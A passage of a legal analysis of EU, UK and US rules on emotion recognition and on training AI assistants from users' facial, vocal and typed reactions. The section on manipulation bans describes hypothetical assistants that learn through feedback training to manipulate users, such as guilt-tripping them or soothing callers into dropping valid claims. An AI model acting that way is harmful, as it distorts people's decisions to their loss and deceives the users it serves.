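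Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties generally apply to a system released before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to release detectors early. Retraining a detector after that date could bring it under these duties, but it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant design change.

### Telling people

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The duty has no grace period for older systems. For 16 months, it is the AI Act's main specific requirement for companies that read consumers' emotions, though the Act's general bans and other laws also apply.

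The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) suggests showing players a central pop-up before a computer game starts, telling them that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, also uses a player's face as its example. The notice must be clear and easy to distinguish from other information, so a sentence buried in the terms of use is not enough. Children must receive the notice in a form they can understand.

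The company must give each person the notice no later than their first exposure to the system. This is easy for a game with one player, but a voice assistant in a living room also picks up the voices of guests, who never saw the message on the owner's phone. If it analyses their emotions, the company would apparently have to inform them too, perhaps through a spoken message.

The guidelines apply the duty to systems that operate "ex post" as well as in real time. This matters for training because a company can store recordings for months before it computes rewards. Suppose a company recorded customer calls in 2025 and decides in 2027 to run an emotion detector on them. The guidelines don't discuss this case, but the sensible reading is that the company must inform the callers first. A notice that the company "may record calls for quality purposes" would not inform them about emotion recognition.

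However, the AI Act's notice need not mention training. The European Commission says that deployers do not have to explain why the system is operating or what else it does with the data, because data protection law covers both. A player could therefore receive a notice that satisfies Article 50(3) without learning that their frowns will be used to train a future product.

The Act's exclusion for development before release also applies here, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that gives customers a trial version of an emotion-reading assistant should therefore expect to have to inform them. A company that fails to give this notice can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

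### When steering feelings becomes illegal manipulation

Two other bans apply to what the finished assistant does. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists them as harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. Both have applied since February 2025, even to systems that use no biometric data. A company that trained a chatbot only on heart reactions and typed complaints would avoid the rules on emotion recognition but could still break these bans.

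Article 5(1)(a) concerns subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

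The ban applies only if the system changes people's decisions, not just their moods. A phone agent that learns to calm angry callers is not banned if they then make the same decisions as before. But if it learns that soothed callers abandon valid insurance claims, their decisions have changed, and the loss could be large enough to count as significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm and the harm has not yet happened.

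The word "purposefully" may be harder to apply when the behaviour came from training. A developer can reward a companion app for keeping users happy and engaged without telling it to make them feel guilty about leaving. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them. It is therefore risky for a company to argue in its defence that no engineer wrote the manipulative messages, especially if the company saw the behaviour in testing and released the app anyway.

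Secretly measuring a user is not by itself a subliminal technique. The chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told*, for example, uses bodily signals secretly, but the user can still read every word it writes. A regulator would probably have a stronger case arguing that the concealed adaptation was manipulative or deceptive, though it would still have to show a distorted decision and significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even without a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The 2025 guidelines give the example of a game that studies children's behaviour and offers them personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A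 game trained to maximise children's visible excitement could end up with the same design without anyone planning it.

The article does not mention loneliness or grief, although lonely or grieving people may be especially susceptible to a companion trained to create attachment. An adult whose only vulnerability is loneliness might therefore have to rely on the manipulation ban, which has stricter conditions.

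The requirement of significant harm narrows both bans. An assistant that flatters its users or adds affectionate farewells may be irritating, but it is unlikely to harm them seriously. A companion that encourages a depressed user to withdraw from friends and treatment is a much stronger case, and harm can build up over many conversations. It may be hardest to prove that the person would otherwise have decided differently. Companies that train on users' reactions often compare versions of an assistant on large numbers of people, so their own tests could provide the evidence.

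## Does European data protection law allow emotional data to be used for training?

The GDPR often allows a company to train AI on people's emotional reactions if it has a valid legal basis and has told people what it is doing. The regulation has no specific rule about emotions, but it is much stricter about data that reveal something about a person's health or that a company uses to identify someone. A single voice recording can fall into both categories. The GDPR also applies to typed complaints and heart emoji reactions, which the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover.

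### Is a reaction personal data?

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it concerns someone who can be identified. A video of a logged-in user frowning clearly qualifies, and so does a reward of −0.9 stored beside the user's account number, even if the score is wrong. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, recognises in its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) on AI models that personal data can be inaccurate because a model inferred it statistically. A detector that mistakes a user's concentration for anger therefore still produces personal data about that user.

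The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which is a problem for emotion scores because they match people's own reports of their feelings only weakly. A company can reduce the problem by recording the score as an estimate of how someone looked or sounded, rather than as the person's emotion.

Deleting names does not make data anonymous if the face or voice could still identify someone. An average over thousands of users, such as the mean reward for short answers, is usually anonymous. But a company has to process individual reactions to calculate the average, and it needs a legal basis for that step.

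### Two definitions of biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special category data unless a listed exception applies. Whether the ban covers a facial expression depends partly on whether it counts as biometric data. The GDPR's definition of biometric data, unlike the AI Act's, requires that the data can single out a specific person. Article 9 also covers biometric data only when a company processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" somebody.

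Software that measures brow muscles to estimate annoyance will therefore usually escape this part of the ban. The measurements may be too coarse to single out one person, and even if they aren't, the company is not using them for that. Kolman (2025), in *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU*, points out that the AI Act's broader definition helps it to cover systems that cannot identify anyone. A detector can thus be high-risk under the AI Act while processing only ordinary personal data under the GDPR. The mismatch also runs the other way, as these examples show (the classifications are inferences from the two texts):

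| Data | Biometric under the AI Act? | Special category under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Facial movements that software turns into a mood score | Yes | Usually not |
| A voiceprint that tells family members apart | Yes | Yes, as biometric data |
| Heart rhythm from a smartwatch | Yes | Probably, as health data |
| A typed message that mentions depression | No | Yes, as health data |

A fairer design can face stricter rules. Measuring each person's expression against their usual one, as Jaques and colleagues did with their sketches, makes a reward somewhat fairer. This is easy on a phone with one owner, but a speaker in a family kitchen first has to work out who is talking. If it does so from their voices, the company is processing biometric data to identify people. Article 9 of the GDPR then applies, though it would not if the speaker treated every voice alike.

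### Health data and inferences

Article 9's list of sensitive data includes mental health but not moods. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban on processing such data also covers data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly. That case concerned public declarations naming an official's partner, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it.

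One irritated reply to an assistant reveals nothing about health, but months of slow, flat speech that software scores as sadness might suggest depression. A company that keeps such a record for each user would struggle to argue that it isn't health data. Nobody has settled where the line between these cases falls. A developer can reduce the risk of crossing it by scoring each reply separately and not keeping a history of users' moods.

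For most voice assistants and chatbots, what people say is a bigger problem than how they sound. The EDPB points to another part of the Meta ruling, which concerns sensitive and ordinary data that a company collects together and cannot separate at the time. The ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. If one conversation in a thousand mentions an illness, a collection of 10,000 has a better than 99.99% chance of containing at least one that does. Read literally, the ruling means that almost any large archive of conversations needs an exception under Article 9, even if the developer only wants to know whether users sounded pleased.

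### What consent can and cannot do

Explicit consent is the most obvious of those exceptions. It requires an express statement, such as ticking a box marked "use the emotions in my voice to train future versions". The consent must also be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Consent is probably not freely given if a company refuses to serve anyone who declines, even though the assistant would work well without the training.

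Workers cannot easily refuse, because the person asking also decides their pay and next contract. The GDPR's recitals warn against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power. Consent from a volunteer who answers an advertisement for a single filmed session is much more convincing than consent from a rater who depends on the work.

Under the GDPR, children can consent on their own to online services processing their data from the age of 16, which member states may lower to 13. Below that age, a parent has to agree. A mature 12-year-old and a 17-year-old cannot be reliably distinguished by voice, and software that estimated age this way would collect even more data about the children it was meant to protect.

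Bystanders may never get the chance to consent. The owner of a smart speaker can agree to have their own voice analysed but not a dinner guest's. The speaker could ignore guests by recognising the owner's voice, but that would mean using biometric data to identify someone. Biometric Update's *UK regulator warns firms off AI emotional analysis* describes a similar concern the British regulator had in 2022 about how anyone could ask for individual consent when gaze-tracking covers a crowd of dozens or hundreds.

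### The case for legitimate interest

A company can often train AI on ordinary personal data without consent. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override it. The EDPB stresses that consent and legitimate interest rank equally as legal bases, and sets out a three-step test for relying on legitimate interest.

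A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as one example. "Making people happier" would be too vague, and a company that got its data by illegally reading its employees' emotions would have difficulty showing that its interest was lawful.

Next, the company must show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and no less intrusive method would do. This is harder to show when emotional signals are weak. In the earlier smile example, a developer needed about 2,500 users per version to detect an improvement from their faces, but only about 150 if it asked them directly. A regulator could reasonably ask why the company filmed thousands of people when it could have sent out a short survey. The company might reply that few people answer surveys and that those who do are unusual. That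 is a fair answer, but the company would need evidence that faces add something the survey misses.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against people's rights. According to the EDPB, authorities may consider the nature of the data, the possible consequences, and what people could reasonably expect given their relationship with the company, the information they received and the settings available to them. Most people who talk to an assistant expect it to process their words, but far fewer would expect it to score their tone of voice to improve a future product. A sentence in a privacy policy may not change that expectation.

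A company that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add protective measures, but the EDPB does not count those the GDPR already requires. Measures that could help include deleting recordings within hours, scoring voices on the user's own device, and letting people opt out without giving a reason.

In the best-known later ruling on user data, in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, though in summary proceedings. The posts were ones that users had chosen to publish and could still make private. Someone who sighs while talking to an assistant at home has not published anything, so the ruling offers very little support for training on sighs, though it offers some for training on chat logs.

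### Budapest Bank

In the leading European case on emotion recognition under the GDPR, Budapest Bank used software to analyse recordings of customer service calls. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* explains that the software searched the recordings for a list of keywords and estimated the speaker's emotional state from their voice. The bank stored the results with each call and used them to monitor call quality, prevent complaints, and rate its call handlers and make them more efficient. It also used them to decide which customers to call back, according to DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022).

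The Hungarian authority opened its investigation in September 2021 and covered the period since May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. According to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), the bank had no valid legal basis, had not weighed its interests against its customers' rights, and lacked adequate safeguards.

The website Conformally reports that the bank had also not told customers it was analysing their calls partly to keep their business, so they could not object. The authority considered analysing every incoming call disproportionate to the risks for the callers, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum adds that employees needed a separate assessment because of their subordinate position.

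The authority fined the bank 250 million forints (roughly €670,000), its highest fine at that time. It ordered the bank to stop including emotions in its voice analysis and gave it 60 days to comply. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers.

The authority did all this without using the GDPR's strictest provisions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not apply Article 9, which covers special categories of data. It also did not apply the rules on automated decisions, because the software only informed what the bank and its staff did next. A company therefore cannot assume that it complies with the GDPR merely because its emotion scores fall outside the special categories.

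The bank's case did not concern training. A company that used callers' irritation as a reward signal in training could argue that its use is milder, since nobody would be called back or marked down because of a score. But some of the bank's purposes related to the caller's own complaint, while training benefits a product that the caller may never use. An honest notice and an easy way to object would fix one of the bank's failings, but the objection to analysing every call would remain, so a developer would do better to use a limited sample.

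### Reusing old recordings

Companies often already have the recordings they would like to train on, but the principle of purpose limitation restricts their reuse. A company that collected recordings to settle disputes about orders cannot train on them just because it later wants to. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one: how closely the purposes are linked, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The EDPB says that this provision may be relevant to AI models and leaves its application to the national authorities.

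Using typed complaints about a chatbot to improve that chatbot has a good chance of passing. The purposes are close, and someone who writes "that's wrong, try again" would hardly be surprised if the company learned from it. Running an emotion detector over three years of calls to an airline is much harder to defend, particularly if the airline then passes the results to another company for a general voice model. The consequences for each caller may be slight, but rebooking a flight has little to do with training a voice model.

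If the company originally relied on consent, it cannot use this test and generally has to ask for consent again. Either way, it must tell people about the new purpose before it starts. This fills a gap in the AI Act, which requires a notice about emotion recognition but does not require that notice to mention training. For example, a player may learn from a pop-up only that a game reads their face, but the game's privacy information should list training as one of the purposes.

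The case against reuse is clearest for data collected under the AI Act's safety exception. Under the Commission's guidance, nobody may use these data for another purpose, a rule the Future of Privacy Forum connects with the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation. The guidance is not binding, but the GDPR is, and its compatibility test would probably also rule out reuse. A worker whose headset measures anxiety near dangerous chemicals has little choice about wearing it, and preventing accidents has no real connection with making a chatbot more pleasant.

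### If the training was unlawful

A company that broke the GDPR while training a model may still be able to use it, depending largely on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract information about the people in the training data or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The authorities must judge this case by case.

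A model trained on people's emotional reactions can retain very little information about any individual. For example, a reward model trained on a million faces to predict which answers tend to please people is unlikely to reproduce any one face. But a model that keeps a separate adjustment for each user (such as "dislikes long lists") does hold personal data. So does a voice model built to imitate a particular speaker, which is one of the EDPB's examples. Training on the wording of conversations carries more risk than training on scores, because language models can memorise text.

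The EDPB describes three situations in which a developer unlawfully used personal data to train a model. In the first, the developer keeps using the model, which still contains personal data. The data protection authority must decide how far the original breach affects the later use. In the second, another company uses a model that still contains personal data. That company should have checked how the developer obtained the data, and in particular whether an authority or court had found an infringement. In the third, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model as long as this involves no personal data, and the earlier breach should not affect its operation.

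The third situation best suits a developer that trained an assistant on frowns. The developer could pay a fine for how it obtained the data and keep the improved assistant, much like a company that breaks the AI Act's workplace ban. The EDPB accepts that authorities may also order the erasure of a whole dataset, or of the model itself, if this is proportionate, and regulators in the United States have already ordered companies to delete models. Erasure would be harder to justify as proportionate if the model contains no personal data.

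An individual can achieve less. A user who successfully asks for erasure can have the recording, the transcript and the emotion score deleted, which keeps them out of future training. Erasure does not remove the frown's influence from the model's parameters, because that influence is mixed with the influence of everyone else's data. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly argues that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data. Withdrawing consent also affects only future processing, and earlier processing remains lawful.

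Retraining without one person's reactions would produce almost the same assistant. Erasure protects that person's privacy, but it cannot correct a model that has learned to flatter people. For someone who wants no part in the training, objecting before it starts helps far more than requesting erasure afterwards, so a company ought to let people object when it records their reactions.

### The British regulator's warning

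The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the narrow definition of biometric data. In 2022 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against using biometric technology to analyse emotions, calling such technology "immature" and "pseudo-scientific". Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for 'emotional analysis'* describes this as the regulator's first blanket warning that a technology was ineffective. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said the ICO had not yet seen any emotion AI that met data protection requirements.

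Biometric Update reports that Bonner was mainly worried about important decisions, such as who gets an opportunity or who faces an investigation, and regarded the technology as harmless for entertainment. Firms that ignored Bonner's warning could face fines. Training falls between entertainment and important decisions. A reward based on a user's frown decides nothing about that user, but it can shape an assistant that millions of people rely on for serious matters. Bonner's scientific objection is also weaker for training, because random errors average out.

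The ICO promised guidance on biometric technologies for spring 2023. The guidance it published in February 2024 covers biometric recognition (identifying people), so it does little to clarify when a company may analyse people's emotions.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is considering whether to make AI training easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that changed the AI Act is already in force, while the part on data protection is still under negotiation. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission's original plan would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest under the GDPR, subject to the usual necessity and balancing tests, and give people an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception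 for sensitive data that a company could not feasibly remove.

The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the provision on legitimate interest because companies can already rely on that basis in some cases (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They welcomed the idea of an exception for sensitive data present only incidentally, subject to conditions.

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position. The text, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes in detail, would add an Article 88bis stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, as Article 6(1)(f) requires.

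The campaign group noyb reads the same article differently, arguing that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, and calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. That seems to go further than the text as KIberblick describes it, because a reference to Article 6(1)(f) normally includes the balancing test. But noyb has a good point about the safeguards. The Council's text refers to the existing right to object in Article 21, which a company can override if it has compelling grounds. The Commission's unconditional right would have better protected someone who does not want their voice in a training set.

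The proposed exception for sensitive data would be of little help to companies that collect such data on purpose. According to KIberblick, it covers only data that end up in the training material incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception could therefore help a developer whose customers happen to mention an illness in a complaint, but not one that records voices to detect depression. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft from May 2026 that excluded data collected through prompts from the exception. If the final law does the same, the exception will not cover what users type to a chatbot, which includes much of their written feedback.

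The Council's text on *pseudonymised* data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers, could matter more in practice. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people they describe. A call centre might replace its customers' names with codes and sell a table of replies and irritation scores to an AI laboratory, which could then perhaps train on the table without the GDPR applying. Raw recordings would be unlikely to qualify, because a voice can identify the speaker. The call centre would still need a legal basis for producing the scores, and a contractor analysing the calls for it would remain bound by the GDPR.

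None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to adding a technology-specific rule to a law that had so far been technology-neutral. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators also disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Members have tabled more than 1,500 amendments to their draft. Parliament must settle its position before it can begin negotiating with the Council, and expects to do so in February 2027.

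## What do laws in the United States and China require?

The United States has no general law on emotion recognition. From January 2027, California will ban employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions. Elsewhere, American companies may often infer people's emotions if they give the required notices or obtain consent. Chinese regulators have proposed that providers of human-like chatbots should watch for emotional distress and ask users before training on their conversations.

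### California's ban at work

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 and three other laws on technology at work. AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). One of the other laws bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

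Under the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an employer may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data (measurements of brain or nerve activity). A surveillance tool is anything that collects employees' "data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics, or behaviors", except a person watching directly.

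Biometrics are only one item on that list, so California's wording also appears to cover software that infers frustration from an employee's emails, whereas the European Commission limits the EU's workplace ban to biometric data. Cities and counties that opposed the California bill complained that it could affect Teams and Slack, according to an April 2026 analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee. The final law does not ban such programs just for storing messages, but it could ban an add-on that uses AI to report how unhappy each member of a team sounds.

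The law does not define "emotional state", which leaves room for argument about written feedback. If an employee types "this is useless, try again" to the company's assistant, software that labels the message "frustrated" is inferring an emotional state. Labelling it "answer rejected" arguably only records a judgement, even if both labels lead to the same reward. A thumbs-down is safer still, because the employee has stated the judgement and no AI has to infer it.

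The wording is also unclear about whose emotions count. The employer must be using the tool "on employees", but the emotional state can be that of "an individual". If a call centre records both sides of a conversation and analyses only the customer's anger, the ban could, read literally, still apply because the same tool also collects the employee's speech. That would be surprising for a law about workers' privacy, and a court might well reject it, but a cautious company would separate the two voices before analysing either.

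### Safety, defence and penalties

The safety clause is badly drafted. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This wording could mean that employers may read emotions for safety reasons, or only that ordinary safety cameras remain legal.

The second reading is more likely. An intermediate draft of the bill exempted tools to the extent that employers used them to ensure safety, but the legislature later removed this from the official summary of the exemptions. Barnes & Thornburg also read the clause as allowing safety tools only if they stay outside the two banned uses. The choice of reading affects devices such as the SmartCap, a headband that measures miners' brain waves to detect fatigue. The EU ban would not cover it, but California bans the collection of neural data whatever the employer infers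 from it. Training a chatbot would not count as ensuring safety under either reading.

The defence exemption covers the development of aircraft for the national airspace and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where a federal statute, regulation or binding contract covers the operation and the tool is reasonably necessary to comply. An AI company with a military contract could not rely on the exemption to film all its testers unless the contract made such monitoring necessary.

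An employer faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg warns that the total could grow large if the authorities count violations per employee, per use or per incident. If a company read the emotions of 200 employees in 50 sessions each, the maximum penalty would be $100,000 counted per employee, or $5 million counted per session. A court can also order the employer to stop, and award punitive damages and legal fees.

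The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Employees will probably not be able to sue on their own, because the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that Senate amendments removed that right. The final text still contains a stray reference to employees recovering a penalty, and GovBuddy's summary describes the earlier version.

### Does the ban cover raters and testers?

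AB 1883 most clearly covers staff who test an unreleased assistant on camera, because they are employees and a camera connected to an emotion detector is a surveillance tool that uses AI. The company could argue that it uses the detector for training rather than for recognising emotions, but it cannot compute the reward without first estimating the emotion. In the Dublin example, the company's best argument under EU law was the exemption for research and product development, but AB 1883 has no such exemption. It has no exception for consent either.

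The April version of the bill expressly protected independent contractors. Business groups asked the legislature to remove that protection, arguing that contractors usually do a specific job for a limited time, and the final law protects only "employees". This looks like a large gap, because AI companies often hire raters as contractors.

The ban in AB 1883 may still cover people hired as contractors to rate AI answers. AB 1883 is now part of California's Labor Code, which presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise. The company generally has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. An AI company would struggle to show that rating AI answers is outside its usual business. AB 1883 also treats a company as an employer when it obtains workers through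 a labour contractor, so hiring raters through an agency would not necessarily avoid the ban.

It doesn't seem to cover job applicants or unpaid volunteers, although the European ban covers both under the Commission's guidance. It may or may not cover someone paid to be filmed for one afternoon, depending on the arrangement.

The law also protects people whom general privacy law does not cover. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, pointed out that the law applies to public employers and to companies too small to fall under the state's consumer privacy act.

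### California's rule on training data

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people rights over the personal information that larger businesses hold about them. Its "consumers" include employees and contractors. Since January 2026, its regulations have required businesses to conduct a *risk assessment* before certain uses of personal information, including some kinds of AI training. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, call the training requirement novel among state privacy laws.

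Part of section 7150(b)(6) applies when a business intends to use personal information to "train a facial-recognition, emotion-recognition, or other technology" that verifies identity or "conducts physical or biological identification or profiling of a consumer". A business "intends to use" information this way if it is already doing so, plans to, lets others do so, or advertises the use.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define physical or biological profiling to include analysing "vocal intonation, facial expression, and gesture", for example to infer emotion. The definition excludes measurements that do not identify a particular consumer and cannot reasonably be linked to one. The regulations define training a technology to include teaching it "to generate a desired output". Francis and Gluck conclude that the rule covers retraining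 and fine-tuning as well as building a new model.

The definition of training therefore describes reinforcement learning well. The difficulty is that the rule also specifies what the company must be training. Applying the wording to some likely cases gives these results, all of them inferences:

| What the company trains | Does section 7150(b)(6) apply? |
|---|---|
| A detector that infers irritation from customers' voices | Yes |
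| A voice assistant that infers its user's mood from their tone | Yes |
| A reward model that scores replies by looking at users' faces | Probably |
| A text-only assistant, with a detector's scores as its rewards | Probably not |
| A text-only assistant, with typed complaints as its feedback | Probably not |

In the fourth case, the customers' personal information helps train a text-only assistant. The assistant does not recognise emotions or analyse anyone's body, so it is not the kind of technology listed in the rule.

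The rule's history supports this reading. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency explains that it removed language on artificial intelligence and generative models from this provision to reduce the processing that the provision covered. The agency wanted to make the rules easier for businesses to apply and to focus on some of the riskiest uses.

A company that trains its own detector on a thousand faces must assess the risks, but one that buys a detector and runs it on a million faces to train a chatbot may not have to, at least under this provision. The buyer would have to assess the risks if it let the supplier use its customers' recordings to improve the detector, because the provision also covers allowing others to train on the data.

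### When another California rule applies

A company that the training rule does not cover may still need a risk assessment, because processing sensitive personal information also requires one. Sensitive personal information includes neural data, health information and the personal information of consumers the business knows are under 16. The list does not include facial expressions, and it covers biometric information only when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely. This is close to the GDPR's approach.

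According to Francis and Gluck, a business must also assess the risks if it systematically observes its employees, contractors, job applicants or students and uses automated processing to infer things such as their behaviour, mental health or "personal preferences". The list does not mention emotions, but a company that films contractors to learn which answers they like is inferring their preferences. It would therefore at least have to assess the risks to contractors whom AB 1883 does not protect, provided that it is large enough for the CCPA to apply.

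In an assessment, a company must state its purpose specifically, so "to improve our services" is too vague. It must identify the minimum information it needs, roughly how many people the processing will affect, how long it will keep the data and what safeguards it plans. It must also consider harms such as discrimination and psychological injury. As under the GDPR, a company that films people's faces would have to explain why a survey would not be enough.

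The rule aims to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. But the company weighs the risks and benefits itself, and Francis and Gluck note that it need not record the benefits or the harms in the report that regulators can demand. The rule is therefore more useful for finding out what a company planned than for checking whether its judgement was reasonable.

A more general provision, section 7002, may restrict training more than the risk assessment does. A company must use personal information in ways that consumers reasonably expect or that are compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Otherwise, the company needs consent. The regulations give the example of a cloud storage company that uses customers' information to develop an unrelated facial recognition service, and describe the link between the two services as weak. They describe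 the link as strong when a company uses information to fix errors in the service the customer asked for.

Under section 7002, as under the GDPR's purpose limitation, a company could probably reuse typed complaints about an assistant more easily than old phone calls. Unlike the training rule, section 7002 applies regardless of what sort of model the company trains.

### Illinois and the right to sue

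The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is the American biometric law that poses the greatest legal risk to companies, because individuals can sue to enforce it. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically.

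People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if greater. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that they need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method, instead of one for every scan. A company that negligently scanned 100,000 users could still owe $100 million.

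The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) does not mention emotions, and whether it applies to emotion recognition depends on how the software works. Most detectors locate points around the eyes, brows and mouth before estimating an expression. A claimant would call this a scan of face geometry, which the Act covers. The company would answer that it never tried to identify anyone and could not do so from its measurements.

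Courts have not settled whether Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers face measurements that cannot identify a person. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that it does not, but that decision does not bind Illinois courts. The ruling would help a company that keeps only a few measurements of how someone's mouth moves, but not one that stores a detailed map of the face with an account name.

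The closest case on emotion is *Wilk v. Brainshark* (2022), about software that analysed videos of sales staff practising their pitches. The claimant said that the software scanned the geometry of her face to assess her presentation, including the emotions she showed. A federal court in Illinois let the main claims proceed. In 2024, another court let a case continue against HireVue, whose video interview software had allegedly analysed applicants' faces. Both decisions came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so neither establishes that emotion recognition violates BIPA.

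It is unclear which voice data count as a "voiceprint". A recording is not automatically one, and the loudness of a sigh does not identify the speaker. However, in *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a court let a claim proceed over a drive-through ordering system that allegedly analysed customers' pitch, volume and other vocal features. A developer that measures many such features to detect irritation could face the same claim, particularly if it also uses them to recognise returning customers.

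BIPA allows an employer to require a release as a condition of employment, whereas European regulators applying the GDPR doubt that workers can consent freely at all. An Illinois rater could therefore have to choose between signing and losing the work. A guest who speaks near someone else's smart speaker has signed nothing, so guests may pose a greater legal risk than employees.

BIPA also forbids companies to sell biometric identifiers or "otherwise profit from" them. In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2021), a federal court in Seattle read this clause narrowly, ruling that a company does not violate it by using face data to improve a product unless selling the product effectively passes on the biometric data itself. On that reasoning, the clause would not stop a company from selling an assistant trained on smiles, though the company could still be liable for collecting the data without a release.

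### Texas and Washington

Texas requires companies to notify people and get their consent before capturing a voiceprint or a record of face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can sue, but the penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a case about facial recognition.

Since January 2026, the Texas law has exempted biometric identifiers used to develop or train AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. An emotion detector normally doesn't identify anyone, and a text-only assistant trained on its scores certainly doesn't. Texas therefore comes close to permitting what an Illinois resident could sue over. However, if a company later uses the identifiers for another commercial purpose, the ordinary rules and penalties apply again.

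Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information about mental health, including what a company infers from data that have nothing to do with health. Consumers can sue under it. A score for one annoyed reply would probably not qualify as mental health information, but a record that suggests depression could. A company would generally need consent to collect such a record, unless the collection were necessary for something the consumer had requested. The act does not protect people in their role as employees. The state's 2017 biometric law has little to do with emotion recognition, since it covers biological patterns that companies use to identify a specific person and excludes photographs, recordings and data generated from them.

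### Laws on neural data

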